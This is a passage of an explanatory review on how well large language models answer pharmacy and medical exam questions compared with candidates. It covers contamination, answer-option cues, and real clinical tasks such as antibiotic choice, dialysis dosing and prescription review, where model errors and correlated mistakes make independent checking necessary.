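Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested whether 17 models avoid choosing a wrong answer when the right one is missing. They replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the above" or "I don't know". On difficult cases from a medical journal with only one of these options added, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and "I don't know" about a quarter of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer. When both options were available, it chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. No doctors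 or students answered the altered questions, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

### Four Spanish exams

The most detailed evidence on whether exam scores mean the same for models as for people comes from Spain, which uses national exams to rank candidates for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. All four exams have the same format, with four options per question. A right answer adds three points and a wrong one subtracts one, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

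In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026), García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 on the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams. They ran each Claude model and each GPT-5.2 effort level through the exams once with a neutral prompt and once with an "expert" prompt, for a total of 12 configurations.

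GPT-5.2 at high effort did best, with 795 right answers (94.8%). In pharmacy, the top configuration got 202 of 206 questions right (98.1%). The table covers the 828 questions with complete data for both candidates and models. The candidates' figures exclude questions they left blank.

| Exam | Questions | Candidates' average | Average of the 12 configurations | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
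| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

Claude Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, came last in all four subjects. With so few models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pharmacy score partly reflects a model's general ability, which would be a problem of discriminant validity.

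The last column compares which questions candidates and models found hard. Item facility is the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly. The researchers calculated it for each question, once for the candidates and once for the 12 configurations, then ranked the questions by each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

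A low correlation could simply be a ceiling effect, since all 12 configurations got 81% of the questions right and those questions can't be ranked against each other. To check this, the researchers simulated models that find the same questions hard as people do but are better at all of them by the same amount. In its simplest form, the simulation assumes

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) + Δ

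where *h* is the share of candidates who got a question right, *q* is a model's chance of getting it right, and Δ is the models' advantage. With a Δ of 3, for example, a question that 80% of candidates got right would give a model a 99% chance. At 50% the model's chance would be 95%, and at 20% it would be 83%.

The researchers chose Δ so that the simulated models scored as well on average as the real ones. Across 2,000 simulations, the expected correlation was 0.63, and it was never as low as 0.40. All 12 configurations also correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with about 51 in the simulation.

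### What the correlation means

The result is good evidence that the models differ from the average candidate in more than how many questions they get right. A teacher can usually assume that a student who gets the hard questions on a topic right also knows the easier material. That assumption is less safe for a model, because how hard a question is for people only moderately predicts how hard it is for models.

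But the correlation doesn't show that the models are less competent, because it compares how the questions rank in difficulty for each group, not how well each group did. The models scored far higher than the candidates. The rankings could differ for a harmless reason, such as models recalling rarely taught facts better than students do. Every question that at least 80% of candidates got right was also answered correctly by at least half of the configurations. The simulation predicted this too, so it isn't evidence that models and candidates are similar, but it does mean that the models had no glaring gaps in what most candidates know.

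The comparison is also limited because the 12 configurations come from only four models, so one model's quirks count several times. If the simulation treated the configurations as independent, that assumption may explain some of the gap between 0.40 and 0.63. The researchers had only combined results for all candidates, so they couldn't check how well two groups of people agree. Students from two universities with different courses might not find the same questions hard either.

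The models' mistakes looked fairly similar to the candidates'. When a configuration answered incorrectly, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time. If it had picked wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates did, the figure would have been 64.9%, which is not significantly different.

The researchers also asked the models how certain they were. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from GPT-5.2 at random, the right one has the higher certainty rating 87% to 90% of the time. So asking GPT-5.2 to rate its certainty as a number helps show which answers are more likely to be wrong, even though a closely related version almost never chose "I don't know" in the test by Guo and colleagues.

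### Questions with missing images

The models received the images for the medicine exam's image questions, but only the text of the image questions in nursing and pharmacy. Each group had 24 image questions.

| | Image questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, images supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% |
| Nursing and pharmacy, images withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% |

The drop was much larger without the images, but the exams also differ, so the study can't show how much the images helped. As on the Japanese technician exam, the models answered many image questions from the text alone. Fourteen of the pharmacy questions had images. The best configuration made only four errors on the whole pharmacy exam, so it got at least ten of those 14 right without seeing the images, and those correct answers are not evidence that it can read an image.

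### Data contamination

A model can also get a question right because the question or its answer was in its training data. This is called data contamination. A contaminated score partly measures memory of the test, so it overstates how the model would do on new questions.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a model's training data, so they have to check indirectly whether it included the exam questions. Huang and colleagues searched public question banks and also asked models to recite 30 of their 480 Chinese pharmacist exam questions. No model could reproduce any of the 30 word for word. A model that can't recite a question may still have seen it in training and retained the answer without the exact wording.

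To check for memorisation, Lasik and colleagues compared contamination estimates for Polish medical and dental exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If models had memorised the older exams, the estimates for 2026 should have been much lower, but they weren't. The low levels of contamination they found may therefore not reflect memorised questions at all.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of them. It may have memorized those questions, but a distinctive set of options can also reveal the question. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memorization caused that whole difference, it would add less than two points to the total score of a model that can reconstruct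 a quarter of the questions.

The best way to avoid testing a model on questions it was trained on is to use questions written after the model was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic had released all the models in the Spanish study before the January 2026 exams, so those exact questions should not have been in the training data, though similar questions from earlier years may well have been. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, MedEvalArena, a test for which researchers can generate new questions.

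Course questions are less likely to be online than licensing exam questions. Spain's health ministry publishes its specialty exams after each round, and anyone can then copy them onto other websites. University teachers usually want to reuse their questions, so they have a reason to keep them private.

Still, an unpublished question may closely resemble a published one. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models* used 120 questions that pharmacy teachers based on popular review books and commercial question banks, which the models may have seen. Questions can also leak when people type them into a chatbot, because the company may use the conversations for training. The researchers in that study opted out of sharing their ChatGPT conversations for training, but a student who pastes in last year's exam might not. Yesil doesn't say whether the 227 infectious disease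 questions had ever been published.

### What the options give away

Multiple-choice options help a test-taker who doesn't know the answer. In the case of the man with MRSA pneumonia, someone who can rule out cefazolin and daptomycin has an even chance of guessing correctly between vancomycin and linezolid. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing, and can narrow the rest down to two options and guess between them. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 90% would mean that it can answer only 80% of the questions without guessing.

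The wording of the options can also hint at the correct answer. On the Spanish exams, always choosing the longest option would score 34.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues.

Scores fall a lot when researchers remove the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 medical questions, using another LLM to mark the free-text answers. The average score across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Some of the drop comes from the questions themselves, because "Which of the following is safe for this patient?" can have many good answers without the options.

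A question that asks for a diagnosis still makes sense without its multiple-choice options. In *ROUNDS* (2026), average accuracy on such questions fell from 76.9% to 57.0% when the options were removed. On a private set of skin cases, which models are unlikely to have seen in training, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.8%.

Lasik and colleagues kept the answer options but changed them, using questions from several Polish exams, including the specialist exam for pharmacists. In some questions, a model had to list every correct statement. In others, the right option became "None of the answers is correct". The best model's score (Qwen3.5-122B) fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, because four statements can form 15 different answers, whereas the original questions had only five options.

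In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change, replacing the right option with "None of the other answers" in questions from a US medical exam. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer in 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the changed questions, by 8.8 to 38.2 points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that models partly rely on matching familiar patterns.

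That conclusion may be too strong. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires a model to be confident that every other option is wrong, which is harder than spotting a right one. The unfamiliar format may also lower scores. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), a similar change cut accuracy from 63.2% to 28.5%, but extra training raised it to 57.7%. The models are unlikely to have learned that much medicine from the extra training, so much of the original drop probably came from the format.

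Training can also produce the opposite bias. MediPhi, a small medical model in the Polish study, did better on the altered Polish questions than on the originals because it chose "None of the answers is correct" too readily.

### What a high score does show

A 90% score is still informative. It is hard to get 98% on a new pharmacy exam without knowing a great deal of pharmacy, and surface cues such as option length can't come close to explaining a score that high. Even without answer options, the 12 models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test got about half of the questions right, where blind guessing would get almost none.

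Exams are imperfect predictors of competence in people too. Some students cram and soon forget the material, and others know the material but are poor at talking to patients. This is one reason pharmacists also have to complete supervised practice. García-Hidalgo and colleagues stress that their results don't establish clinical performance for the human candidates either.

Students would probably also do worse without options, but most of these studies didn't test students. One that did, *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, reports parallel patterns in humans and LLMs. A 30-point drop therefore shows that the original score overstated what a model can answer without options, but not that the model knows less than a student. With options, models often score far higher than students. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, three chatbots scored 93% to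 96% on German medical questions that students got right 35% of the time on average.

A pharmacist and a model that tend to fail on different questions could catch some of each other's mistakes. On the 147 Spanish questions where the candidates' most popular answer was wrong, candidates averaged 24.4% and the models 79.5%.

The argument from students to models supports only the conclusion that a model that scores 90% on questions it has not seen before probably knows most of the material that similar questions cover. Its advice on patients would have to be tested as well before concluding that it is competent to give it.

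## Answers about real patients and how to check them

In an exam, the examiner has already chosen the relevant facts. The question about the man with MRSA pneumonia included his kidney function and platelet count because the answer depended on them. On a ward, those two results are among dozens in the patient's record. If the pharmacist doesn't enter them, the model has to prompt the pharmacist for them or generate an answer without them.

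A model can raise many more false alarms when it lacks information. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review by Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which a model searched hospital notes for bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes in a large vein). When the model saw only parts of the notes, it correctly cleared 35% of uninfected patients, a measure called specificity. With the missing parts added, specificity rose to 75%, so false alarms fell from 65 to 25 per 100 uninfected patients.

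A real case also has no list of options, and the best step may not be a drug. In another study in the review, 13% of the models' recommendations for 84 blood culture cases were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'. Most of the errors were failures to recommend a heart ultrasound when the infection might have reached the heart or blood vessels. A multiple-choice question about the best antibiotic would not have revealed these errors.

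The right drug can also depend on the hospital. Suppose 5% of *E. coli* samples resist ciprofloxacin at one hospital and 40% at another. Before the laboratory has tested a patient's sample, ciprofloxacin may be a reasonable choice at the first hospital and a bad one at the second. Many hospitals publish these percentages in a table called an antibiogram. A chatbot that doesn't have the table must rely on national guidelines or whatever its training data contained.

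Finally, most exams deduct the same for every wrong answer, but the harm a wrong answer does to patients varies widely. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite a case where GPT-3.5 planned treatment for cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal brain infection common in people with advanced HIV. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had shown that starting early increases deaths. MacDougall points out in the interview with UCSF School of Pharmacy that an unnecessary antibiotic can also harm other patients, because it promotes resistance.

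### Infectious disease cases

Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty-eight of the studies (90%) reported at least one safety problem, but this does not mean that 90% of answers were bad. Nineteen studies reported incomplete answers, ten reported unsafe recommendations and ten reported made-up content.

AI models agreed with specialists on antibiotic treatment about 50% of the time on average. In a study of 44 real patients with bloodstream infections, GPT-4 suggested an appropriate first treatment for 64%, and 16% of its plans were potentially harmful. Models were better at choosing an antibiotic than at setting its dose and duration. In a comparison of 14 models, accuracy ranged from 30% to 100% for the choice of antibiotic and from 0% to 92% for dose and duration.

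These figures are probably too low for current models, since the models tested most often in the review were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The reviewers rated 24 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and 21 used invented or simplified cases. Invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones, so they may overstate how well models would do on a ward.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared exam questions and real cases. In October 2025, four models and three resident doctors at a Chinese hospital answered 250 questions from a practice book for the infectious disease specialist exam, which the doctors were preparing for.

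| | 207 simpler questions | 43 complex case questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resident doctors | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 62.1% |
| Grok 3 | 87.9% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 54.5% |

The second column shows the share of available points, with deductions for wrong choices. The doctors' ten-point lead over the best model in that column was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 across all five groups), and neither were the differences on the simpler questions. The study had only 43 complex questions, so it could easily have missed a real gap.

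Tuberculosis accounted for many of the errors on the simpler questions. GPT-5, Grok 3 and Gemini each got 14 to 17 tuberculosis questions wrong, while the doctors got 12 wrong and DeepSeek-R1 got seven wrong. Wu and colleagues suspect that the first three models learned mostly from Western texts, which reflect countries where tuberculosis is rarer. But the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 the questions in Chinese and the other models in English, so translation may explain part of the difference.

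The models and doctors then worked through ten real cases, and three senior doctors rated their answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 4.48 | 4.60 |
| Doctors alone | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Doctors with a model's help | 4.67 | 4.90 |

Only the differences in completeness were significant. That gain is plausible, because a model's answer can easily remind a doctor of a test she forgot to list. But ten cases from one hospital are too few to show whether patients would do better.

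A high average rating can hide a bad answer, as one of the ten cases shows. A patient with chronic lung disease had pneumonia after influenza and kept getting worse despite antiviral and antibacterial drugs. This should have raised suspicion of invasive aspergillosis, a fungal lung infection that kills about half of the critically ill influenza patients who get it. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 left it out of their three most likely diagnoses. Grok 3 was then given test results that pointed to the fungus, but its answer still described immediate antifungal treatment as unnecessary. Even so, its average accuracy rating across the ten cases was 4.33 out of 5.

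### Doses for patients with failing kidneys

Patients with failing kidneys need lower drug doses, but these are hard to work out during dialysis because it removes some of the drug at a rate that depends on the machine's settings. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether free chatbots could work out such doses. The three invented patients were a woman whose kidneys had stopped producing urine, a boy on continuous dialysis and a toddler on unusually intensive dialysis. The first two needed cefepime and the toddler needed meropenem, both antibiotics related to penicillin.

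Six investigators put the same questions to six chatbots between July and September 2025. They compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, and with a consensus they had reached beforehand from the literature and their own experience. An answer agreed fully if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched. Each investigator also asked one chatbot the same questions three times. The last column shows the average gap between the highest and lowest daily dose, as a percentage of the lowest.

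| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

A variation of 469% means that ChatGPT's highest dose was, on average, almost six times its lowest for the same patient. Some doses were dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system. Too little of either drug can leave the infection untreated.

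Claude made two errors in one answer about meropenem for the 10 kg toddler. It correctly calculated how fast dialysis would clear the drug, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the consensus was 800 to 1,200 mg. It also converted its own dose into 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times the correct conversion. A nurse who followed the daily dose would give less than half of what the child needed, while one who followed the hourly rate would give more than three times the right amount.

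Hambrick and colleagues argue that LLMs get doses wrong because they imitate dosing advice they have read instead of calculating. That can't be the whole explanation, because 95% of the answers that used equations used appropriate ones. Claude's errors came in the step from a correct calculation to a dose.

Warnings about uncertainty didn't help much in telling a model's good answers from its bad ones, because Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none.

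The study is limited to three difficult cases and to free versions of the chatbots, apart from two investigators' Copilot subscriptions. It has no human comparison, so it can't show how much six pharmacists working alone would have differed from one another. Claude matched the investigators' consensus more than twice as often as it matched Lexicomp, which shows that the two standards conflict.

### Is a specialised medical tool safer?

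OpenEvidence, an LLM-based medical search tool, performed best in the kidney study. The company says that almost two thirds of US physicians use it. But a University of Wisconsin–Madison study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found serious errors in its advice too, according to *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (Smith, 2026). The tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply. These examples don't measure how often the tool is wrong, but they show that the answers of a specialised tool also need checking.

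OpenEvidence's lead over general chatbots may not last either. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a 2026 study that compared OpenEvidence and a second clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The three general models did better on every test, including one based on 100 real questions from physicians. They were also newer than the free models in the kidney study.

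*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports on research by the company Doximity, which found that its own dose-checking tool outperformed general AI models. The finding is plausible given the kidney study, but Doximity has a commercial interest in it.

### Where models beat pharmacists

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from prescription review, in which a pharmacist checks a prescription for errors before the patient gets the drug. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built a test called RxBench from Chinese training textbooks for clinical pharmacists. They tested 18 models on it and gave a 100-question version to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals.

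| | 51 questions with one right option | 10 questions with several right options | 39 short-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.1% | 80.0% | 0.431 |
| Most senior pharmacists | 90.2% | 23.3% | 0.322 |
| Junior pharmacists | 83.3% | 22.4% | 0.245 |

Grok-4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came first in one of the three columns. The short-answer score runs from 0 to 1 and covers both naming the type of error and proposing what to do about it. An answer that names the wrong type gets zero.

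The leading models' advantage on short answers is more impressive than their lead on single-answer questions, where Grok-4 beat the most senior pharmacists by only two questions out of 51. Yang and colleagues call that two-question lead significant, but a paired test with one answer per question can't support this, so they presumably pooled the answers of several pharmacists. The short-answer questions gave no options to choose from, and the best model still scored about a third higher than the senior pharmacists. Weaker models had no such advantage, and GPT-4o, at 0.230, scored below the junior group.

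The conditions favoured the models. The pharmacists had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question, and no reference books. At work they could look up a dose or call the doctor. Hospital pharmacists also tend to specialise, while the test covered topics from heart disease to pregnancy. RxBench shows that good models answer more questions correctly than pharmacists working from memory under time pressure. That is useful, but it doesn't compare the models with pharmacists who can look things up.

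Models did worse on a harder test that was closer to a pharmacist's actual job. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), by the same team that studied the 2024 Chinese pharmacist exam, tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a national pharmacy competition. The models were asked to list everything wrong with the prescriptions. The best model, Kimi, found 190 of the 270 problems (70.4%), and the model listed as GPT-4o-mini found the fewest, 122 (45.2%).

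If both studies named the model correctly, the model that scored highest on the 227 infectious disease questions missed more than half of the problems in these prescriptions. The comparison is rough because the prescriptions were in Chinese and followed Chinese rules. The model's name is also in some doubt, because the same team listed ChatGPT 5.4 in its exam study that month.

Huang and colleagues did not count false alarms in the main result, so a model could improve its score by objecting to everything. A pharmacist who has to read twenty false alarms for each real warning may soon stop reading the warnings.

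### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

The November report on the 227-question study calls for independent verification of AI answers. On MacDougall's 100 difficult questions, an early ChatGPT gave useful answers about 40% of the time, and other researchers later found about 90% with a newer version. MacDougall asks, "Who decides which 10 percent?" A high average isn't enough, because someone still has to work out which answers are wrong.

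Checking an answer with a second model is less useful if the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose that each model gets 20 of the 227 questions wrong, or about 9%. If their errors are independent, the second model gets about 9% of the first model's 20 missed questions wrong, so both are wrong on about two (20 × 20/227). If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on ten.

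| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 189 | 197 |
| Only one right | 36 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |

If two models made errors independently, their agreement would be excellent evidence that an answer was right. Both would rarely be wrong on the same question, and even then they would often choose different wrong options. If they shared half their errors, they might well choose the same wrong option each time. They would then agree on 207 answers, ten of them wrong. Their agreement would cut the risk of a wrong answer from 9% to 5%, compared with well below 1% if their errors were independent.

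Real models share many of their errors. In the prescription study, the five models were either all right or all wrong on 51.5% of the problems. If their errors were independent, that would happen on only about 7%. The results for each type of problem also imply that all five models missed the same problem at least 32 times out of 270. Independent errors would produce about three such problems, or six after allowing for some types being harder than others.

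This is expected of models that learn from much of the same text. If most websites repeat an outdated dose, several models may learn it. They may also miss the same unusual detail in a case. Comparing models from different companies is probably better than comparing two versions of the same model, but the five models in the prescription study each came from a different company.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. GPT-4o-mini gave very consistent results when Huang and colleagues repeated the test a day later, even though it missed more than half of the problems. Repeating a question can expose an unreliable answer, since two different doses for the same patient can't both be the best one, but getting the same dose twice shows only that the model is consistent.

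### Checking against a guideline or drug reference

A guideline or drug reference can be wrong or out of date, but it is a better check because its errors usually have little to do with the model's. For a known drug and a common infection, the check may take only a few minutes.

Suppose a model recommends linezolid for the man with MRSA pneumonia. A pharmacist can confirm in the guideline that linezolid is a recommended treatment, then look up its dose and interactions in a drug reference. The laboratory report shows whether the man's strain is susceptible. Linezolid can react dangerously with several common antidepressants, so she also has to check which drugs he takes. If the model never received the list of his other medicines, checking its reasoning would not reveal a dangerous interaction with one of them.

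It matters that she opens the source herself, because a real paper can be about a different situation, as with the miscarriage question in the Wisconsin study. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

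References help least in the cases where doctors most need advice. For the toddler on intensive dialysis, there is little published evidence, and Lexicomp didn't always match the specialists' consensus. In such a case, the pharmacist needs a specialist's advice and, if the laboratory offers it, a measurement of the drug level in the patient's blood. Nearly all the chatbots' answers in the kidney study recommended such measurements.

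Hospitals can also arrange the work so that errors do less harm. MacDougall describes systems in which AI scans a hospital's antibiotic use and flags patients for a pharmacist to review. A false alarm takes some of the pharmacist's time but doesn't change anyone's treatment. Missing a patient is still a risk unless the hospital keeps its usual checks.

### Students who revise with AI

A student who revises with a chatbot has the same problem as the pharmacist but less knowledge to solve it. A model with 91% accuracy would get about 90 of 1,000 practice questions wrong, and a student who is still learning the subject may not notice the errors.

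Right answers can also come with wrong explanations. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility Study on the Use of Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on 50 pharmacology questions at a polytechnic in Singapore. ChatGPT-4o got 42 right, but six of those answers had invalid explanations, for example because of a miscalculation. Across the four models, 14 of 152 right answers, or about 9%, had invalid explanations. A student who only compares the letter with the answer key would miss these errors.

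The references were much worse. ChatGPT-4o supplied 99 links, of which 86 were dead or led to something other than the cited source. Only three of the other 13 supported the answer. Copilot did better, with 78 working links out of 85, but fewer than half of those were relevant. Newer tools that search before answering rarely invent references, as the OpenEvidence results suggest. Students still need to read the source to see whether it supports the answer.

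All four models answered every recall question correctly but scored between 46% and 69% on questions that required analysis. Each level had only 11 to 13 questions, but the pattern fits the weaker results on higher-order questions in the pharmacy study. It makes sense to trust a chatbot more for "Which enzyme does this drug block?" than for a case with three interacting drugs, and to check its answers about such cases in a textbook.

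Chatbots can also write practice questions. Two experts rated 96 pharmacology questions written by ChatGPT-4o at 3.93 out of 4 for accuracy, but their comments were more critical. Many questions had only one plausible option, so a student could get them right without knowing the subject, and some confused related terms such as potency and affinity. The questions are good enough for a quick self-test, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a student is ready for the exam.

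How students use the chatbot probably matters as much as which one they choose. Reading its answer takes little effort, but students who answer first and then compare get practice at recalling the material. MacDougall built a tutor bot that asks students what they already know and quizzes them. More than half of his students used it, and 80% of those found it valuable, though he doesn't report whether they learned more. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence in education and training* (2026), the General Pharmaceutical Council, Britain's pharmacy regulator, accepts AI as a positive tool when students use it appropriately, but warns of overreliance and the loss of core skills.

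### Exams without supervision

Unsupervised multiple-choice exams are now hard to defend as a basis for grades. A student who would get 60% on his own can paste the questions into a free chatbot and get about 90%, so his score may not measure what he knows. MacDougall says that tools for detecting AI writing don't work very well, and a multiple-choice exam has no writing for them to check.

Making the questions harder for AI is at best a temporary solution. Some models still struggle with images and chemical structures, but GPT-5.5 answered nearly all such questions correctly on the Japanese pharmacist exam. Students with access to the best models would gain an unfair advantage, and honest students would face a harder exam.

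The simplest fix is to hold graded exams in a supervised room without chatbots and keep unsupervised quizzes for practice. For take-home work, MacDougall favours live discussion, in which a teacher questions students about what they know. A teacher could ask a student who chose linezolid what she would do if the patient's platelet count were low. If she understood the case, she can answer in a minute, which she probably couldn't do if she had copied the answer. The drawback is that ten minutes each for 120 students takes 20 hours, though questioning a random quarter of the class takes five hours and still gives everyone a reason to prepare.

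Teachers can also test how well students check a chatbot's answers. They could give students a drug reference, a patient's results and a chatbot's answer about that patient, and ask them to find what is wrong with the answer. The toddler's meropenem dose would make a good question, since a student can find the tenfold error with a single division.
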